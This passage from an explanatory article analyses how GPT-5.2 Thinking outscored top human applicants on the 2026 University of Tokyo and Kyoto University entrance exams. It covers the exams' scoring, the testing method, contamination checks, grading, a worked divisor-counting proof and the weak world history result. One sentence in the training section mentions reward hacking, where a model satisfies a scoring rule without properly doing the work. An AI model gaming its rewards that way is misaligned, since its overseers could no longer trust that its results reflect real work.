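# ChatGPT's scores on the 2026 University of Tokyo and Kyoto University entrance exams

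## What are these entrance exams, and what did ChatGPT score?

In April 2026 LifePrompt, an AI startup in Tokyo, reported that ChatGPT had outscored the top admitted applicants to the University of Tokyo and Kyoto University, Japan's two most selective national universities. LifePrompt ran the test with the newspaper Nikkei and Kawaijuku, a private cram school for entrance exams. They tested GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. On the University of Tokyo's science track, it scored 503.59 out of 550, while the highest score among admitted applicants was 453. That applicant was in Science III, the admission category that leads mainly to medicine and is the hardest to enter. On the humanities track, the model scored 452, and the top admitted applicant, in Humanities III, scored 434.

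Press accounts drop the decimals. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) gives scores of 503 and 452 for ChatGPT and 453 and 434 for the humans. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams* gives the same four scores and attributes the human ones to the university's announcement. AcademicJobs' *Breaking Down UTokyo's 2026 General Selection Announcement* (2026) gives a more exact human score in science, 453.60. That article has visible errors elsewhere, but its figure agrees with the press accounts and would put ChatGPT's lead in science at almost exactly 50 marks. ChatGPT also beat the top scores among students admitted to law and medicine at Kyoto. It had failed Tokyo's exam two years earlier.

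### The two stages

The University of Tokyo admits nearly all its undergraduates through two exams. The first is the Common Test, a national multiple-choice exam held every January. About 464,000 people took it on January 17 and 18, 2026, according to *2026年共通テストの結果を総まとめ！* (2026), a summary of the results by the educational publisher Obunsha. Kyodo's *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects* reports that some 813 universities and colleges use the marks in admissions.

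According to the official subject list, *令和８年度大学入学者選抜に係る大学入学共通テスト出題教科・科目の出題方法等* (2025), the Common Test's Japanese paper lasts 90 minutes, is worth 200 marks and covers modern prose, classical Japanese and classical Chinese. A test in a single history, geography or civics subject lasts an hour and is worth 100 marks. The University of Tokyo counts 1,000 Common Test marks in all, including 100 for information (computing and data), which it added in 2025.

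The second-stage exam follows in late February. Each national university sets and grades its own. Most of Tokyo's exam requires candidates to answer in their own words or show their working, and a person grades the answers with partial credit. In its application guidelines for 2025 entry, the University of Tokyo (2024) said that almost every question in the Japanese paper requires a written answer and that the paper always includes a longer writing question. History and geography require short essays. In mathematics, the university wants candidates to explain their reasoning so that someone else can follow it. The English paper has some machine-marked questions. The university also promised to stay within the high-school curriculum and said that it values the ability to connect pieces of knowledge over the amount a candidate has memorised.

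The university can use Common Test marks to turn applicants away before the second stage, and it also counts them toward the final total. In 2025, the lowest mark that got an applicant through to the second stage was 770 out of 1,000 for Science III and 814 for Science II.

In 2026 the university admitted 2,990 of 8,329 applicants, according to AcademicJobs. That is about 2.8 applicants for each one admitted, which sounds mild for the most prestigious university in the country. It is in fact close to the national average: Kawaijuku (2026) counted 235,310 applicants to the main round at all national and public universities, or 2.9 per place. What makes Tokyo hard is who applies. The rules allow each person only one application in the main round, so a student who tries for Tokyo gives up the chance to try for Kyoto in the same round, and few people take that gamble without good reason to expect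 a pass. (ChatGPT was under no such rule. No human applicant could have sat both universities' main-round exams in the same year.)

### The six categories at Tokyo

Applicants to the University of Tokyo choose one of six categories instead of a department. Admitted students all spend their first two years in the College of Arts and Sciences, then move to a specialist faculty according to their preferences and grades. Their category largely determines which faculties they can enter. The table combines the number of places listed in the 2025 guidelines with the lowest and highest total scores of that year's successful applicants, which the university published in *令和７(2025)年度 一般選抜（前期日程）第１段階選抜合格者成績及び第２次学力試験合格者成績* (2025).

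| Category | Leads mainly to | Places, 2025 | Lowest admitted total, 2025 | Top admitted score, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanities I | Law | 401 | 336.29 | 438.54 |
| Humanities II | Economics | 353 | 332.24 | 418.42 |
| Humanities III | Letters, education | 469 | 321.93 | 420.03 |
| Science I | Engineering, physical sciences | 1,108 | 321.00 | 444.05 |
| Science II | Agriculture, pharmacy, life sciences | 532 | 313.15 | 423.86 |
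| Science III | Medicine | 97 | 368.67 | 473.06 |

Applicants to the three science categories all sit one set of papers, and applicants to the three humanities categories all sit another, so one ChatGPT total per track is enough to compare with all six categories. Science III applicants also have an interview on a third day, but it does not count toward the 550 marks.

ChatGPT's 50-mark lead over the best human in science was roughly twice as large as either of two gaps in the 2025 results. In every category that year, the average successful applicant scored 20 to 28 marks more than the lowest-scoring one. The lowest-scoring successful applicant to Science III scored about 20 marks more than the average successful applicant to Science I.

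The top Science III total fell from 473.06 in 2025 to 453.60 in 2026. ChatGPT's 503.59 would have been the highest in either year, though totals from different years are not exactly comparable because the exams differ.

### How the university computes the total

The final ranking rests on a single number out of 550. The university shrinks the Common Test from 1,000 marks to 110 and adds the second-stage marks as they stand:

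**Total = Common Test marks × 110/1000 + second-stage marks (out of 440)**

Suppose a hypothetical candidate scored 900 of 1,000 on the Common Test and 300 of 440 at the second stage. The Common Test would contribute 900 × 110/1000 = 99 marks, for a total of 99 + 300 = 399. That is slightly above the 2025 average for successful applicants to Science III, which was 395.27.

The second stage therefore makes up 80% of the total mark. A candidate needs about nine extra marks on the Common Test to offset one mark lost at the second stage. The 440 second-stage marks are split as follows.

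| Subject | Science track | Humanities track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese | 80 | 120 |
| Mathematics | 120 | 80 |
| Foreign language | 120 | 120 |
| Science, two subjects at 60 each | 120 | none |
| History and geography, two subjects at 60 each | none | 120 |
| **Total** | **440** | **440** |

Science-track candidates choose two subjects from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science, while humanities-track candidates choose two from Japanese history, world history and geography. Most candidates take English as their foreign language, but the alternatives include German, French and Chinese. Everyone takes Japanese and mathematics, though the papers differ between tracks. The science-track mathematics paper is worth 120 marks, more than the entire Common Test.

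Most of ChatGPT's lead must have come from the second-stage papers, where the answers are mainly written. In January, LifePrompt had the model take the 2026 Common Test, and Kyodo News reported that it earned 97% of the available marks across 15 subjects, which converts to about 107 of 110 marks. In 2025, applicants who reached the Science III second stage averaged 901 on the Common Test, which converts to 99. The Common Test, which is multiple-choice, can therefore account for perhaps 8 marks of a 50-mark lead over an applicant at that average, and fewer over one who did better.

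The decimals allow a closer guess. If the graders gave only whole marks at the second stage, the .59 in 503.59 must come from the Common Test conversion, and only a Common Test mark ending in 69 produces it. The one that fits a score rate of about 97% is 969, which converts to 106.59. That leaves 397 of 440 for the second stage, or 90%. This estimate would be unreliable if the graders gave any half marks.

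### Who ran the test

LifePrompt helps companies adopt AI. Its head, Satoshi Endo, graduated in engineering from the University of Tokyo in 2021 and founded the company in 2023. In *AI時代の組織の形と身につけていくべき能力*, slides for a meeting on education policy in Tokyo, Endo (2025) described its business as building AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step office tasks) and preparing company data for them to use. He also listed five earlier rounds of exam tests, the first in July 2023, and said the company chose university entrance exams because many Japanese people are familiar with them. He concluded that anyone would soon be able to hire a University of Tokyo-level brain cheaply. LifePrompt has a commercial interest in striking results, so it is important that someone else graded the written answers.

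That was Kawaijuku, one of Japan's largest cram schools, whose teachers prepare applicants for these exams. Nikkei, the country's main business newspaper, took part in the study and published the results on April 27, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* (2026).

The study tested three American models: GPT-5.2 Thinking, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview (an early release), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini also scored higher than the top admitted applicant in science, and Claude cleared the pass mark in every category at Tokyo.

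ChatGPT is OpenAI's chatbot, and it uses several models. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in three versions: Instant for quick everyday answers, Thinking for harder work and Pro for the most difficult questions. In *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), OpenAI recommends Thinking for tasks such as "working through math and logic step by step".

GPT-5.2 Thinking is a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Language models produce text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. An ordinary model starts its answer immediately, so an early mistake tends to carry through to the end. A reasoning model can use its working to try an approach, check a result against the question and start again before it writes the answer for the user. Developers commonly train this behaviour by giving a model many problems with checkable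 answers and reinforcing the kinds of working that led to correct ones.

The extra working takes time and computing power, and developers who use GPT-5.2 through OpenAI's programming interface can set how much of it the model does. It helps most on problems with many steps that depend on one another, such as those in a mathematics exam. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking, without tools and at the highest effort setting, got every question right on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. Contestants in that competition submit only a final number for each problem, while Tokyo's mathematics exam also gives marks for the argument.

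## How was ChatGPT tested and graded?

LifePrompt gave ChatGPT the exam questions as images, and instructors from Kawaijuku graded its written answers. LifePrompt then added the Common Test marks and compared the totals with the highest scores among admitted applicants. The press accounts agree on this outline but omit details that can affect a score, including the prompt, the number of attempts and how much reasoning LifePrompt allowed the model.

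### The papers and the date of the run

The questions came from the main-round second-stage exams at Tokyo and Kyoto, according to Japan Forward's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exams* (2026). Applicants sat the Tokyo exam on February 25 and 26, and LifePrompt announced its results on April 27. No account gives the date ChatGPT was tested, but March 2026 is a reasonable guess because Endo dated the company's two earlier Tokyo tests to March 2024 and March 2025.

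LifePrompt may have chosen its models before the exam. It used Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, although Anthropic and Google both released newer versions in February. The cram school Toshin (2026) used those newer versions when it ran its own test on the exam days. Keeping the older ones would make sense if LifePrompt wanted to test each model on both the Common Test in January and the second-stage exam, since the two results go into one total. The timing hardly matters for ChatGPT, because LifePrompt and Toshin both used GPT-5.2.

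### Turning the questions into images

Kyodo News reported that LifePrompt converted the questions into image data, and Japan Forward reported that it scanned them. Models that accept images typically divide a picture into small patches, turn each patch into numbers, and process these with any text in the prompt. The model therefore has to recognise every character, formula and graph before it can work on the question. In Tokyo's Japanese paper, the text runs in vertical columns from right to left, and in the classical Chinese passages small marks beside the characters show the reading order. Physics diagrams may contain information that is not in the text. A model that misreads an exponent or axis label loses marks even if the rest of its reasoning is correct.

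Using images of the questions probably lowered ChatGPT's score, if it had any effect, because images make the test harder than typed text would. Toshin typed in the text and used images only for figures. The images did not lower ChatGPT's mathematics scores at Tokyo, where it got full marks on both papers. In the other subjects, the accounts do not separate marks lost to misreading from marks lost to bad answers.

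Tokyo's English exam also has a listening section, which can't be given to the model as an image. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2*, a reference page for developers, lists only text and images as inputs the model accepts. LifePrompt must have given the model a transcript, used other software to transcribe the recording, or left out the listening questions and adjusted the marks. A transcript would turn the listening test into an easier reading test, because the model could go back over any sentence. Japan Forward puts the English score at around 90%, but none of the accounts explains how the listening marks counted toward it.

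Drawing is a similar problem, since OpenAI lists text as the model's only output. At least one question on the 2026 mathematics exam required a drawing, according to Toshin, but ChatGPT still got full marks on both mathematics papers. It may have written code to plot the figure, or the graders may have accepted a description in words and equations. An applicant who only described the figure would probably have lost a few marks, so ChatGPT's perfect score could be slightly too high.

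### The prompt and the length limits

No account quotes the prompt. Its wording can affect written answers a good deal, because it can tell the model to show its working, write in the style Japanese examiners expect, or keep to a certain length.

Length limits are a particular difficulty with the Tokyo exam because some questions state them in characters, while others set them only through the number of lines on the answer sheet. If LifePrompt scanned only the question booklet, the model's input did not include the line limits. Toshin allowed 30 characters per line and stated the resulting limit. LifePrompt's method is unknown, but Asia Business Daily reported that ChatGPT lost marks for answers that were too long, so the graders enforced at least some limits.

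Language models tend to be bad at keeping to a character count because they read and write text in tokens, chunks that may hold one Japanese character, several, or only part of one. The number of characters in a draft is therefore not directly available to the model. A reasoning model can count the characters in its working before it gives a final answer, but it does not always do so.

### Settings and tools

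The model called "ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking" in the app is called "GPT-5.2" in OpenAI's programming interface, and the two routes have different controls. Developers choose among five levels of reasoning effort, and the default is "none". In the app, the highest level is "heavy", which OpenAI offers to Pro subscribers. The press accounts use the app's name for the model, which may mean that LifePrompt used the app. Either way, reasoning was almost certainly switched on, since a model that answered immediately would be unlikely to get full marks on a difficult mathematics paper. The accounts don't give the level of reasoning LifePrompt allowed.

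ChatGPT can also search the web and write and run Python code. It can use code to do calculations and to crop and enlarge parts of an image. OpenAI recommends turning Python on for visual tasks. The company's own results for GPT-5.2 Thinking give an idea of how much tools can improve scores.

| What OpenAI measured | Tool | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about charts in scientific papers (CharXiv) | Python | 82.1% | 88.7% |
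| University-level questions with images (MMMU Pro) | Python | 79.5% | 80.4% |
| ChatGPT answers without errors | Search | 88.0% | 93.9% |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | Search and Python | 34.5% | 45.5% |

The gains range from about 1 to 11 percentage points. None of these tests closely resembles a Tokyo paper, so they are only a rough guide to the possible gain there. A gain of 5 percentage points across the whole second stage would be 22 marks, less than half of ChatGPT's lead in science but more than its 18-mark lead in humanities.

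### One attempt or several?

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. The accounts give a single score for each exam paper and do not mention how many times LifePrompt ran the model on it. If LifePrompt ran the model once on each paper, another run might have produced a total somewhat higher or lower than 503.59. If it ran the model several times on each paper and reported the best result, 503.59 overstates the model's typical performance.

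A made-up example shows roughly how much picking the best run could raise a score. If totals from repeated runs followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 marks, with about two thirds of them within 8 marks of the average, the best of three runs would be about 7 marks above the average. Picking the best of three separately in each of the five second-stage subjects would add about 15 marks, if the subjects varied independently and by equal amounts. The real spread could be smaller or larger. It would have to be several times larger for this kind of selection to produce a 50-mark lead, but selection could account for most of the lead in humanities.

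There is no evidence that LifePrompt picked its best runs.

### Could the model have seen the answers?

If a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data, or the model found them during the test, its score partly measures recall. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes a high score much less meaningful.

GPT-5.2 could not have seen the 2026 papers in training. OpenAI gives the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, as August 31, 2025. That is 178 days before the first day of Tokyo's exam. The Common Test, in January, also came after the cutoff. OpenAI released the model on December 11, and its developer page lists only one version, dated the same day, so there is no sign of a later version trained on newer data. The training data very probably included many past Tokyo papers with published solutions, but applicants practise on the same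 papers, so this is closer to ordinary preparation than to a leak.

Web search is the more serious worry, because cram schools write model answers on the day of the exam and post them online. Toshin ran its test immediately after the papers ended because it expected questions and answers to spread on the internet. By March, a model with web access could have looked up a worked solution to almost any question.

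There is good evidence that LifePrompt prevented this in the Common Test. Kyodo News reported that LifePrompt blocked access to search engines, and IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams* (2026) says that it blocked external websites too, though that article draws on Kyodo's reporting. The evidence is weaker for the second-stage exam. The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exam After Failing Two Years Ago* is the only account to mention any such restriction. It is the transcript of a talk show in which a reporter says that ChatGPT could not search the internet and relied on its internal data. He may have carried over a condition from the Common Test in January, but he gave both science scores to two decimal places, which the other press accounts of the result do not, so he may have had a fuller source.

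Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the result as a whole, even without a firm statement from LifePrompt about search. ChatGPT earned only 25% of the marks in Tokyo's world history paper. Cram schools post model essays for history as well as solutions for mathematics, and a model that copied them would have scored far higher and kept to the length limits. In Toshin's test, GPT-5.2 also scored above 80% on both tracks on the exam days themselves, when there had been little time for answers to spread.

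### Who graded the answers?

Kawaijuku's instructors graded the written answers, according to Asia News Network. The accounts do not say who marked the rest, but this hardly matters because the body that runs the Common Test publishes the correct answers to its multiple-choice questions.

Grading the written answers required more judgement. The University of Tokyo does not publish its marking scheme, so Kawaijuku used its own. Its instructors are well placed to do this because the school runs mock versions of Tokyo's exam, but they may have been more or less strict than the university, which graded the human applicants. The difference is probably small in mathematics, since competent graders will usually agree that a complete proof deserves full marks. In Japanese and history, graders have to decide how much credit to give a partial or badly organised answer, and differences of a couple of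 marks per question add up.

Nothing suggests that Kawaijuku graded generously. Its graders gave ChatGPT only a quarter of the marks in world history, despite its fluency, and took marks off for length. They knew they were grading an AI, because some of them compared its answers with the previous year's. The accounts do not include the number of instructors who marked each answer or any mention of a second marking to check for consistency.

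Some instructors had also graded ChatGPT's answers in 2025. Asia Business Daily reported their view that "the quality of written arguments improved significantly compared to last year." They singled out the science-track mathematics paper, where they found the reasoning highly sophisticated and much closer to a model answer. ChatGPT had scored below half marks on that paper in 2025 because of mistakes and gaps in its explanations.

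This comparison is useful because the same people graded both sets of answers, so a change of graders cannot explain the difference they saw. It is still an impression, because the exams were different and the graders knew which answers came from the newer model. The marks support it in mathematics, where the score rose from 38 to 120. A written proof earns full marks only if the argument is complete, so better final answers alone cannot explain that rise.

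### Adding up the marks

LifePrompt combined the second-stage marks with the Common Test result on the university's 550-mark scale. The second stage is worth 440 of those marks, though Japan Forward describes all 550 as if they came from it. Kyodo News and Asia Business Daily make clear that the totals include the Common Test.

To get a total, LifePrompt also had to decide which optional subjects to count. An applicant must commit to two, but a tester who runs every option can pick the best two afterwards. Asia Business Daily refers to 11 subjects at each university. Tokyo's two tracks together require only nine, even when Japanese and mathematics are counted twice because each track has its own papers, so LifePrompt may well have tested the model on some extra options.

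Choosing different science subjects could have added at most 12 marks, because ChatGPT scored above 90% in physics and chemistry, the pair probably chosen.

It matters much more in humanities. By a rough calculation, about 107 of the 452 marks came from the Common Test, 80 from mathematics and 108 from English. That leaves about 157 of the 240 marks available in Japanese and the two optional subjects, which ChatGPT could plausibly have earned with or without world history. If world history was one of the two options, it contributed 15 marks, and ChatGPT must have earned about 79% of the marks in Japanese and the other option. If LifePrompt left world history out, ChatGPT earned about 65% across Japanese and two options with higher scores.

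If world history did count, the total of 452 is conservative, because ChatGPT beat the best human applicant despite a very low world history score. If it did not count, the choice of subjects may have decided the comparison, because replacing a 25% score with a 70% score on a 60-mark paper adds 27 marks, more than ChatGPT's winning margin of 18.

### Comparing the totals with the human scores

LifePrompt compared each of ChatGPT's totals with the highest total the university had announced for that track. The University of Tokyo does not publish the top applicant's marks by subject, so only totals can be compared. The top applicant to Science III may well have beaten ChatGPT in Japanese.

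The best applicants already come close to full marks on the Common Test, which is multiple-choice. According to the university's figures, the highest 2025 Common Test marks among applicants who reached the second stage were 989 out of 1,000 for Science III and 990 for Science I. Both are above the 97% that ChatGPT scored on the 2026 test.

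## How did ChatGPT get full marks in Tokyo's science mathematics paper?

Mathematics was ChatGPT's strongest subject in Tokyo's second-stage exam. It earned all 120 marks on the science-track paper, up from 38 in LifePrompt's 2025 test. Without that 82-mark rise, ChatGPT would not have ranked first in 2026. Its total would have been 421.59, about 32 below the top admitted score but still comfortably above the 2025 pass mark for Science III.

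### The 2026 paper

The paper had six problems and lasted 150 minutes, according to AcademicJobs' *Tokyo University 2026前期 Secondary Science Math Deemed Historically Hardest Level* (2026). That gives candidates an average of 25 minutes per problem, and each problem is worth 20 marks if all carry equal marks. A second AcademicJobs article lists calculus, probability, geometry and complex numbers among the topics, and cites analysts who called the paper the hardest since the 2000s.

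The cram schools were more restrained. Toshin said that the science paper had become harder. Fumihiko Kimura (2026), who teaches mathematics at Kawaijuku, agreed in *2026大学入試分析 数学*, a review of the year's university papers. Every problem began with a part that candidates could attempt, which he took as the university's effort to keep them from handing in blank pages, but many of the later parts were difficult. He advised aiming for high marks on problem 2, on probability, and problem 4, on tangents to the graph of a cubic function. The humanities paper included all of problem 2 and two parts of problem 4, so some of the science paper was within reach of candidates who had studied less mathematics.

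Problem 6 was about whole numbers, and Kimura judged its second part so hard that few could expect to solve it in the time allowed. It is fairly easy to get some marks on a paper like this but very hard to get full marks. ChatGPT's improvement also can't be explained by the 2026 paper being easier than the previous one.

The time limit makes the paper much harder for people but hardly affects a model. In Toshin's test, the models finished mathematics in under 20 minutes. A candidate who starts problem 6 with ten minutes left may have to abandon a promising approach, while a reasoning model has time to try several and still write out a full solution.

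### Marks for the argument

LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *2026 AIME I Problem 8* reproduces a question from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which marks only the final answer. Contestants must find how many divisors of 17017¹⁷ leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 12. The count is 26,244, and they submit its last three digits, 244. A contestant who reached 244 through two mistakes that cancelled out would receive full credit.

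At Tokyo, that person would lose most of the marks. Unlike Tokyo, some other national universities publish an outline of their marking schemes. Nagoya Institute of Technology's *令和8年度 前期日程 数学* (2026) lists the grading points for one problem as finding the derivative and examining the maxima and minima, using the second derivative to find the curve's inflection points, working out its general shape, and accurately carrying out a fairly complicated integral. Candidates can earn credit for each of these even if a later step goes wrong.

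Justifying an answer can be much harder than finding it. Kimura gives the example of a Kyushu University problem that asked candidates to find the curve where a tilted cylinder meets a coordinate plane. He expected most candidates to notice that the curve was an ellipse, but only the strongest to derive its equation with a proper argument.

### A worked problem

Problem 6 on the Tokyo paper concerned how many divisors of a number leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and how many leave a remainder of 2. The exercise below is a textbook result about the same counts. It does not use the university's wording and, judging by Kimura's description, is much easier than the second part of problem 6.

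Let A(n) be the number of positive divisors of n that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and B(n) the number that leave a remainder of 2. Show that A(n) is never smaller than B(n), and find when the two are equal.

For example, the divisors of 28 are 1, 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28. Their remainders are 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 1, so A(28) = 4 and B(28) = 2.

1. Set aside the factors of 3. A divisor that is a multiple of 3 leaves no remainder and belongs to neither count, so any factors of 3 in n make no difference.

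2. Sort the other primes by remainder. Primes such as 7, 13 and 19 leave 1, and primes such as 2, 5 and 11 leave 2.

3. Find the remainder of a product. Multiplying by a remainder-1 prime changes nothing. Two remainder-2 primes multiplied together give 2 × 2 = 4, which leaves 1, so they cancel in pairs. A divisor therefore leaves 1 if it contains an even number of remainder-2 primes, counting repeats, and 2 if it contains an odd number.

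4. Give each divisor a score of +1 if it leaves 1 and −1 if it leaves 2. The scores of all the divisors add up to A(n) − B(n).

5. Split that sum into brackets, one for each prime. Multiplying out (1 + 7)(1 + 2 + 4) produces every divisor of 28 exactly once. Replacing each number with its score gives (1 + 1)(1 − 1 + 1) = 2, which matches 4 − 2. The same method works for any n because the score of a product is the product of the scores.

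6. Work out each bracket. If a remainder-1 prime appears a times in n, its bracket is a + 1 ones added together, or a + 1. If a remainder-2 prime appears b times, its bracket is 1 − 1 + 1 − ..., which ends at 1 when b is even and 0 when b is odd.

7. Draw the conclusion. No bracket is negative, so A(n) − B(n) is never negative. It is zero exactly when at least one remainder-2 prime appears an odd number of times in n.

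Listing the divisors of the numbers 1 to 12 provides a check. According to step 7, the counts should be equal for 2, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 11, and they are. For the other six numbers, step 6 gives a difference of 1 for each of 1, 3, 4, 9 and 12, and a difference of 2 for 7. These differences add up to 7.

Counting how many numbers each divisor goes into also gives the total, without any factorising. The divisor 1 goes into twelve of the numbers from 1 to 12, 4 goes into three, and 7 and 10 go into one each, which makes 17 divisors with a remainder of 1. The divisor 2 goes into six, 5 into two, and 8 and 11 into one each, which makes 10 with a remainder of 2. The difference is again 7.

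### Where a grader would give partial credit

Suppose that this exercise were worth 20 marks. A grader might divide them as follows, though the split is invented.

| Part of the argument | Marks | A typical way to lose them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting aside 3 and sorting the other primes | 3 | Treating 3 as if it left a remainder of 1 or 2 |
| The rule about even and odd numbers of remainder-2 primes | 4 | Stating the rule after trying a few cases |
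| Splitting the sum into brackets | 7 | Writing down the product without saying why it equals the sum |
| Showing that A(n) is never smaller than B(n) | 2 | Overlooking that a bracket can be zero |
| Finding exactly when they are equal | 4 | Showing that an odd power gives equality, but not that nothing else does |

An answer that reached both correct conclusions by testing the numbers 1 to 12 and spotting the pattern might get only 3 or 4 marks. An answer that made the whole argument but left out the second half of the equality condition might get 18. To get full marks on all six problems, ChatGPT had to avoid even omissions like that one.

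### Questions that ask for a drawing

In Toshin's test, Claude got as far as the formulas on a problem that required a drawing, but could not produce the figure.

The first problem on Kyoto University's 2026 science paper, another on which ChatGPT got full marks, is a useful example. It defines a function for x between 0 and 1, where a is a number greater than 1 and log is the natural logarithm:

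f(x) = 1 / (x² (log(a/x))²)

Candidates have to find every pair (a, k) for which the graph of f meets the horizontal line at height k exactly twice, then draw the set of those pairs.

Differentiating shows that f falls until x reaches a/e and rises afterwards (e is about 2.718). If a is at least e, the turning point lies outside the interval, so the graph only falls and the line meets it at most once. If a is less than e, the graph comes down from infinity to a lowest height of (e/a)², then climbs towards 1/(log a)² as x approaches 1, without reaching it. The line meets the graph twice exactly when

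1 < a < e and (e/a)² < k < 1/(log a)²

A numerical check supports this. When a = 2, k must lie between about 1.85 and 2.08. For k = 2, the graph and the line meet twice, near x = 0.54 and x = 0.95.

The drawing shows the region between two falling curves. As *a* approaches 1, the lower curve approaches a height of about 7.39 and the upper one rises without limit. The curves touch at the point (e, 1), where they have the same slope, and the region includes none of its boundary. This description and the inequalities cover everything an examiner could check in a sketch. A grader checking whether the candidate understood the region could reasonably give full marks for them, but one who took the instruction to draw literally would deduct some.

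Japanese examiners generally care more about the reasoning than the picture, which helps a model that writes well but draws badly. Kimura discusses a proof question from Kagoshima University and doubts that its graders would accept "clear from the graph" as a justification, though he is unsure how much they wanted candidates to write.

If the drawing on the Tokyo paper was worth 5 marks, a grader who refused all of them would have left ChatGPT with 115.

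### From 38 to 120

A score of 38 is 32%, or a little over six marks per problem. Asia Business Daily does not say how many of the lost marks came from mistakes and how many from gaps in the explanations. The score could mean that the model reached the right answers but needed to get better at writing proofs, or that it could only do the opening parts and needed to get better at mathematics. The 2025 answers may well have included some of both.

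In 2026 the graders mostly praised the argument and found it much closer to a model answer, the kind of full solution a cram school writes for its students. In the exercise above, a model answer would explain why the sum splits into brackets and prove the equality condition in both directions.

Toshin, another cram school, used its own graders and marking scheme and similarly reported that AI models could now write out the thinking behind a solution accurately as well as get the answer right. Their agreement makes it less likely that Kawaijuku's graders were simply impressed by fluent writing.

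Full marks also don't show how much the model improved, because GPT-5.2 may have barely solved the second part of problem 6, or it may have been able to solve much harder problems.

### What in the training could explain the gain?

On the day it released GPT-5.2, OpenAI published an account of the model's results in mathematics and science, but did not explain the training that led to them. OpenAI wrote that strong mathematical reasoning lets a model follow logic over many steps, keep quantities consistent and avoid subtle errors that build up. Long written solutions require these abilities, and graders' complaints in 2025 were partly about such errors.

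The main figure is for FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems with answers that a computer can check. GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 40.3% of the problems in the first three of its four difficulty tiers, using Python and maximum reasoning effort. The research group Epoch AI tested the model on the fourth and hardest tier. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* gives scores on that tier of 17% for GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" effort setting and 31% for the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro.

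Tokyo's paper should be easier than FrontierMath for a model that has wide knowledge and can keep trying different approaches. FrontierMath draws on mathematics that people learn at university or later, while Tokyo's paper stays within the high-school curriculum and gets much of its difficulty from unfamiliar combinations of ideas and a shortage of time. This could explain how a model missed more than half of one set of FrontierMath problems and none of Tokyo's.

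FrontierMath scores are weak evidence of how well a model writes an argument, since a computer checks only the answer. OpenAI's better evidence is a proof by GPT-5.2 Pro. Researchers asked the model to settle an open question in statistics, which was whether a standard estimation method reliably improves with more data when the data follow a bell curve with a known average and an unknown spread. They gave it no outline or intermediate steps. The model proved that the method does improve, and the researchers and outside experts checked the proof. The model then extended the result to other cases.

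LifePrompt used Thinking instead of Pro, so this example shows what the same family of models could do, but the tested version might not have done as well. The Decoder reports that mathematicians who reviewed Pro's FrontierMath solutions were mostly positive, though some criticised a lack of precision. OpenAI also warns that its models can make mistakes or rely on unstated assumptions.

The most likely cause of the gain is reinforcement learning, the training on checkable problems that produces reasoning models, though this is an inference. According to slides from Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII, 2025), this training works well for reasoning models when the problems have clear answers and are at least as hard as the original model can handle. School and contest mathematics provides a huge number of such problems.

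When training rewards only the final answer, a model that reaches 244 through faulty reasoning on the contest question about 17017¹⁷ receives the same reward as one that reasons correctly. NII describes an alternative, process rewards, which also score the steps. These give the model more frequent feedback and make training more stable, but they risk reward hacking, where the model learns to satisfy the scoring rule without doing the work properly.

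OpenAI may have used process rewards or had people or other models grade complete proofs, but it may not have needed to do much of either. Once a model has found and checked a correct solution, writing it out is comparatively easy, and many of the gaps in a weak answer occur where the writer did not know why a step was true. Better problem-solving could therefore account for most of the improvement in the explanations too. This account seems simpler, but the published evidence is not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

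ChatGPT's training on a large amount of mathematical writing probably helped as well. Number theorists know that six times the difference A(n) − B(n) in the exercise is the number of ways to write n as x² + xy + y², where x and y are integers. Few 18-year-olds will have seen this fact, but it almost certainly appeared in ChatGPT's training data. ChatGPT could therefore have recognised the counts in problem 6 at once and used methods that usually work on them, even though the problem itself was new.

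## Why did ChatGPT get only a quarter of the marks in world history?

Asia Business Daily reports that the graders found "knowledge but weak logical connections" in ChatGPT's world history answers, which scored 25%. The paper is worth 60 marks, so ChatGPT earned about 15.

Even a borderline applicant needs a score rate on the second-stage exam about twice as high as ChatGPT's in world history. The lowest-scoring successful applicant to Humanities III in 2025 had a total of 321.93. Even with full marks on the Common Test, which convert to 110, that person would have needed 212 of the 440 second-stage marks, or 48%.

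### What the paper asks for

Candidates have 150 minutes for their two history and geography subjects. The world history paper has kept roughly the same form for many years. Candidates first write a long essay, usually of 500 to 600 characters, and often must use and underline a set of given terms. They then write several explanations of a few lines each, and the last question mostly requires names and terms. The answer sheet holds 30 characters per line, so a 20-line essay can have at most 600 characters, or roughly 250 to 300 English words.

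None of the accounts of ChatGPT's result describes the 2026 essay question, but the University of Tokyo's statement of aims for an earlier paper gives a good idea of the type. Candidates read part of a 1964 speech by U Thant, then the UN secretary-general, at the launch of the UN Conference on Trade and Development. The first part of the question was about what he called the political liberation of peoples. Candidates had to use specific events, with four given terms as a guide, to show that many countries in Asia and Africa became independent after the Second World War but that their later progress was far from smooth. The second part asked how the gap between rich and poor countries had arisen and how people had tried to close it. The university wanted an explanation of how the world economy was structured, with historical detail.

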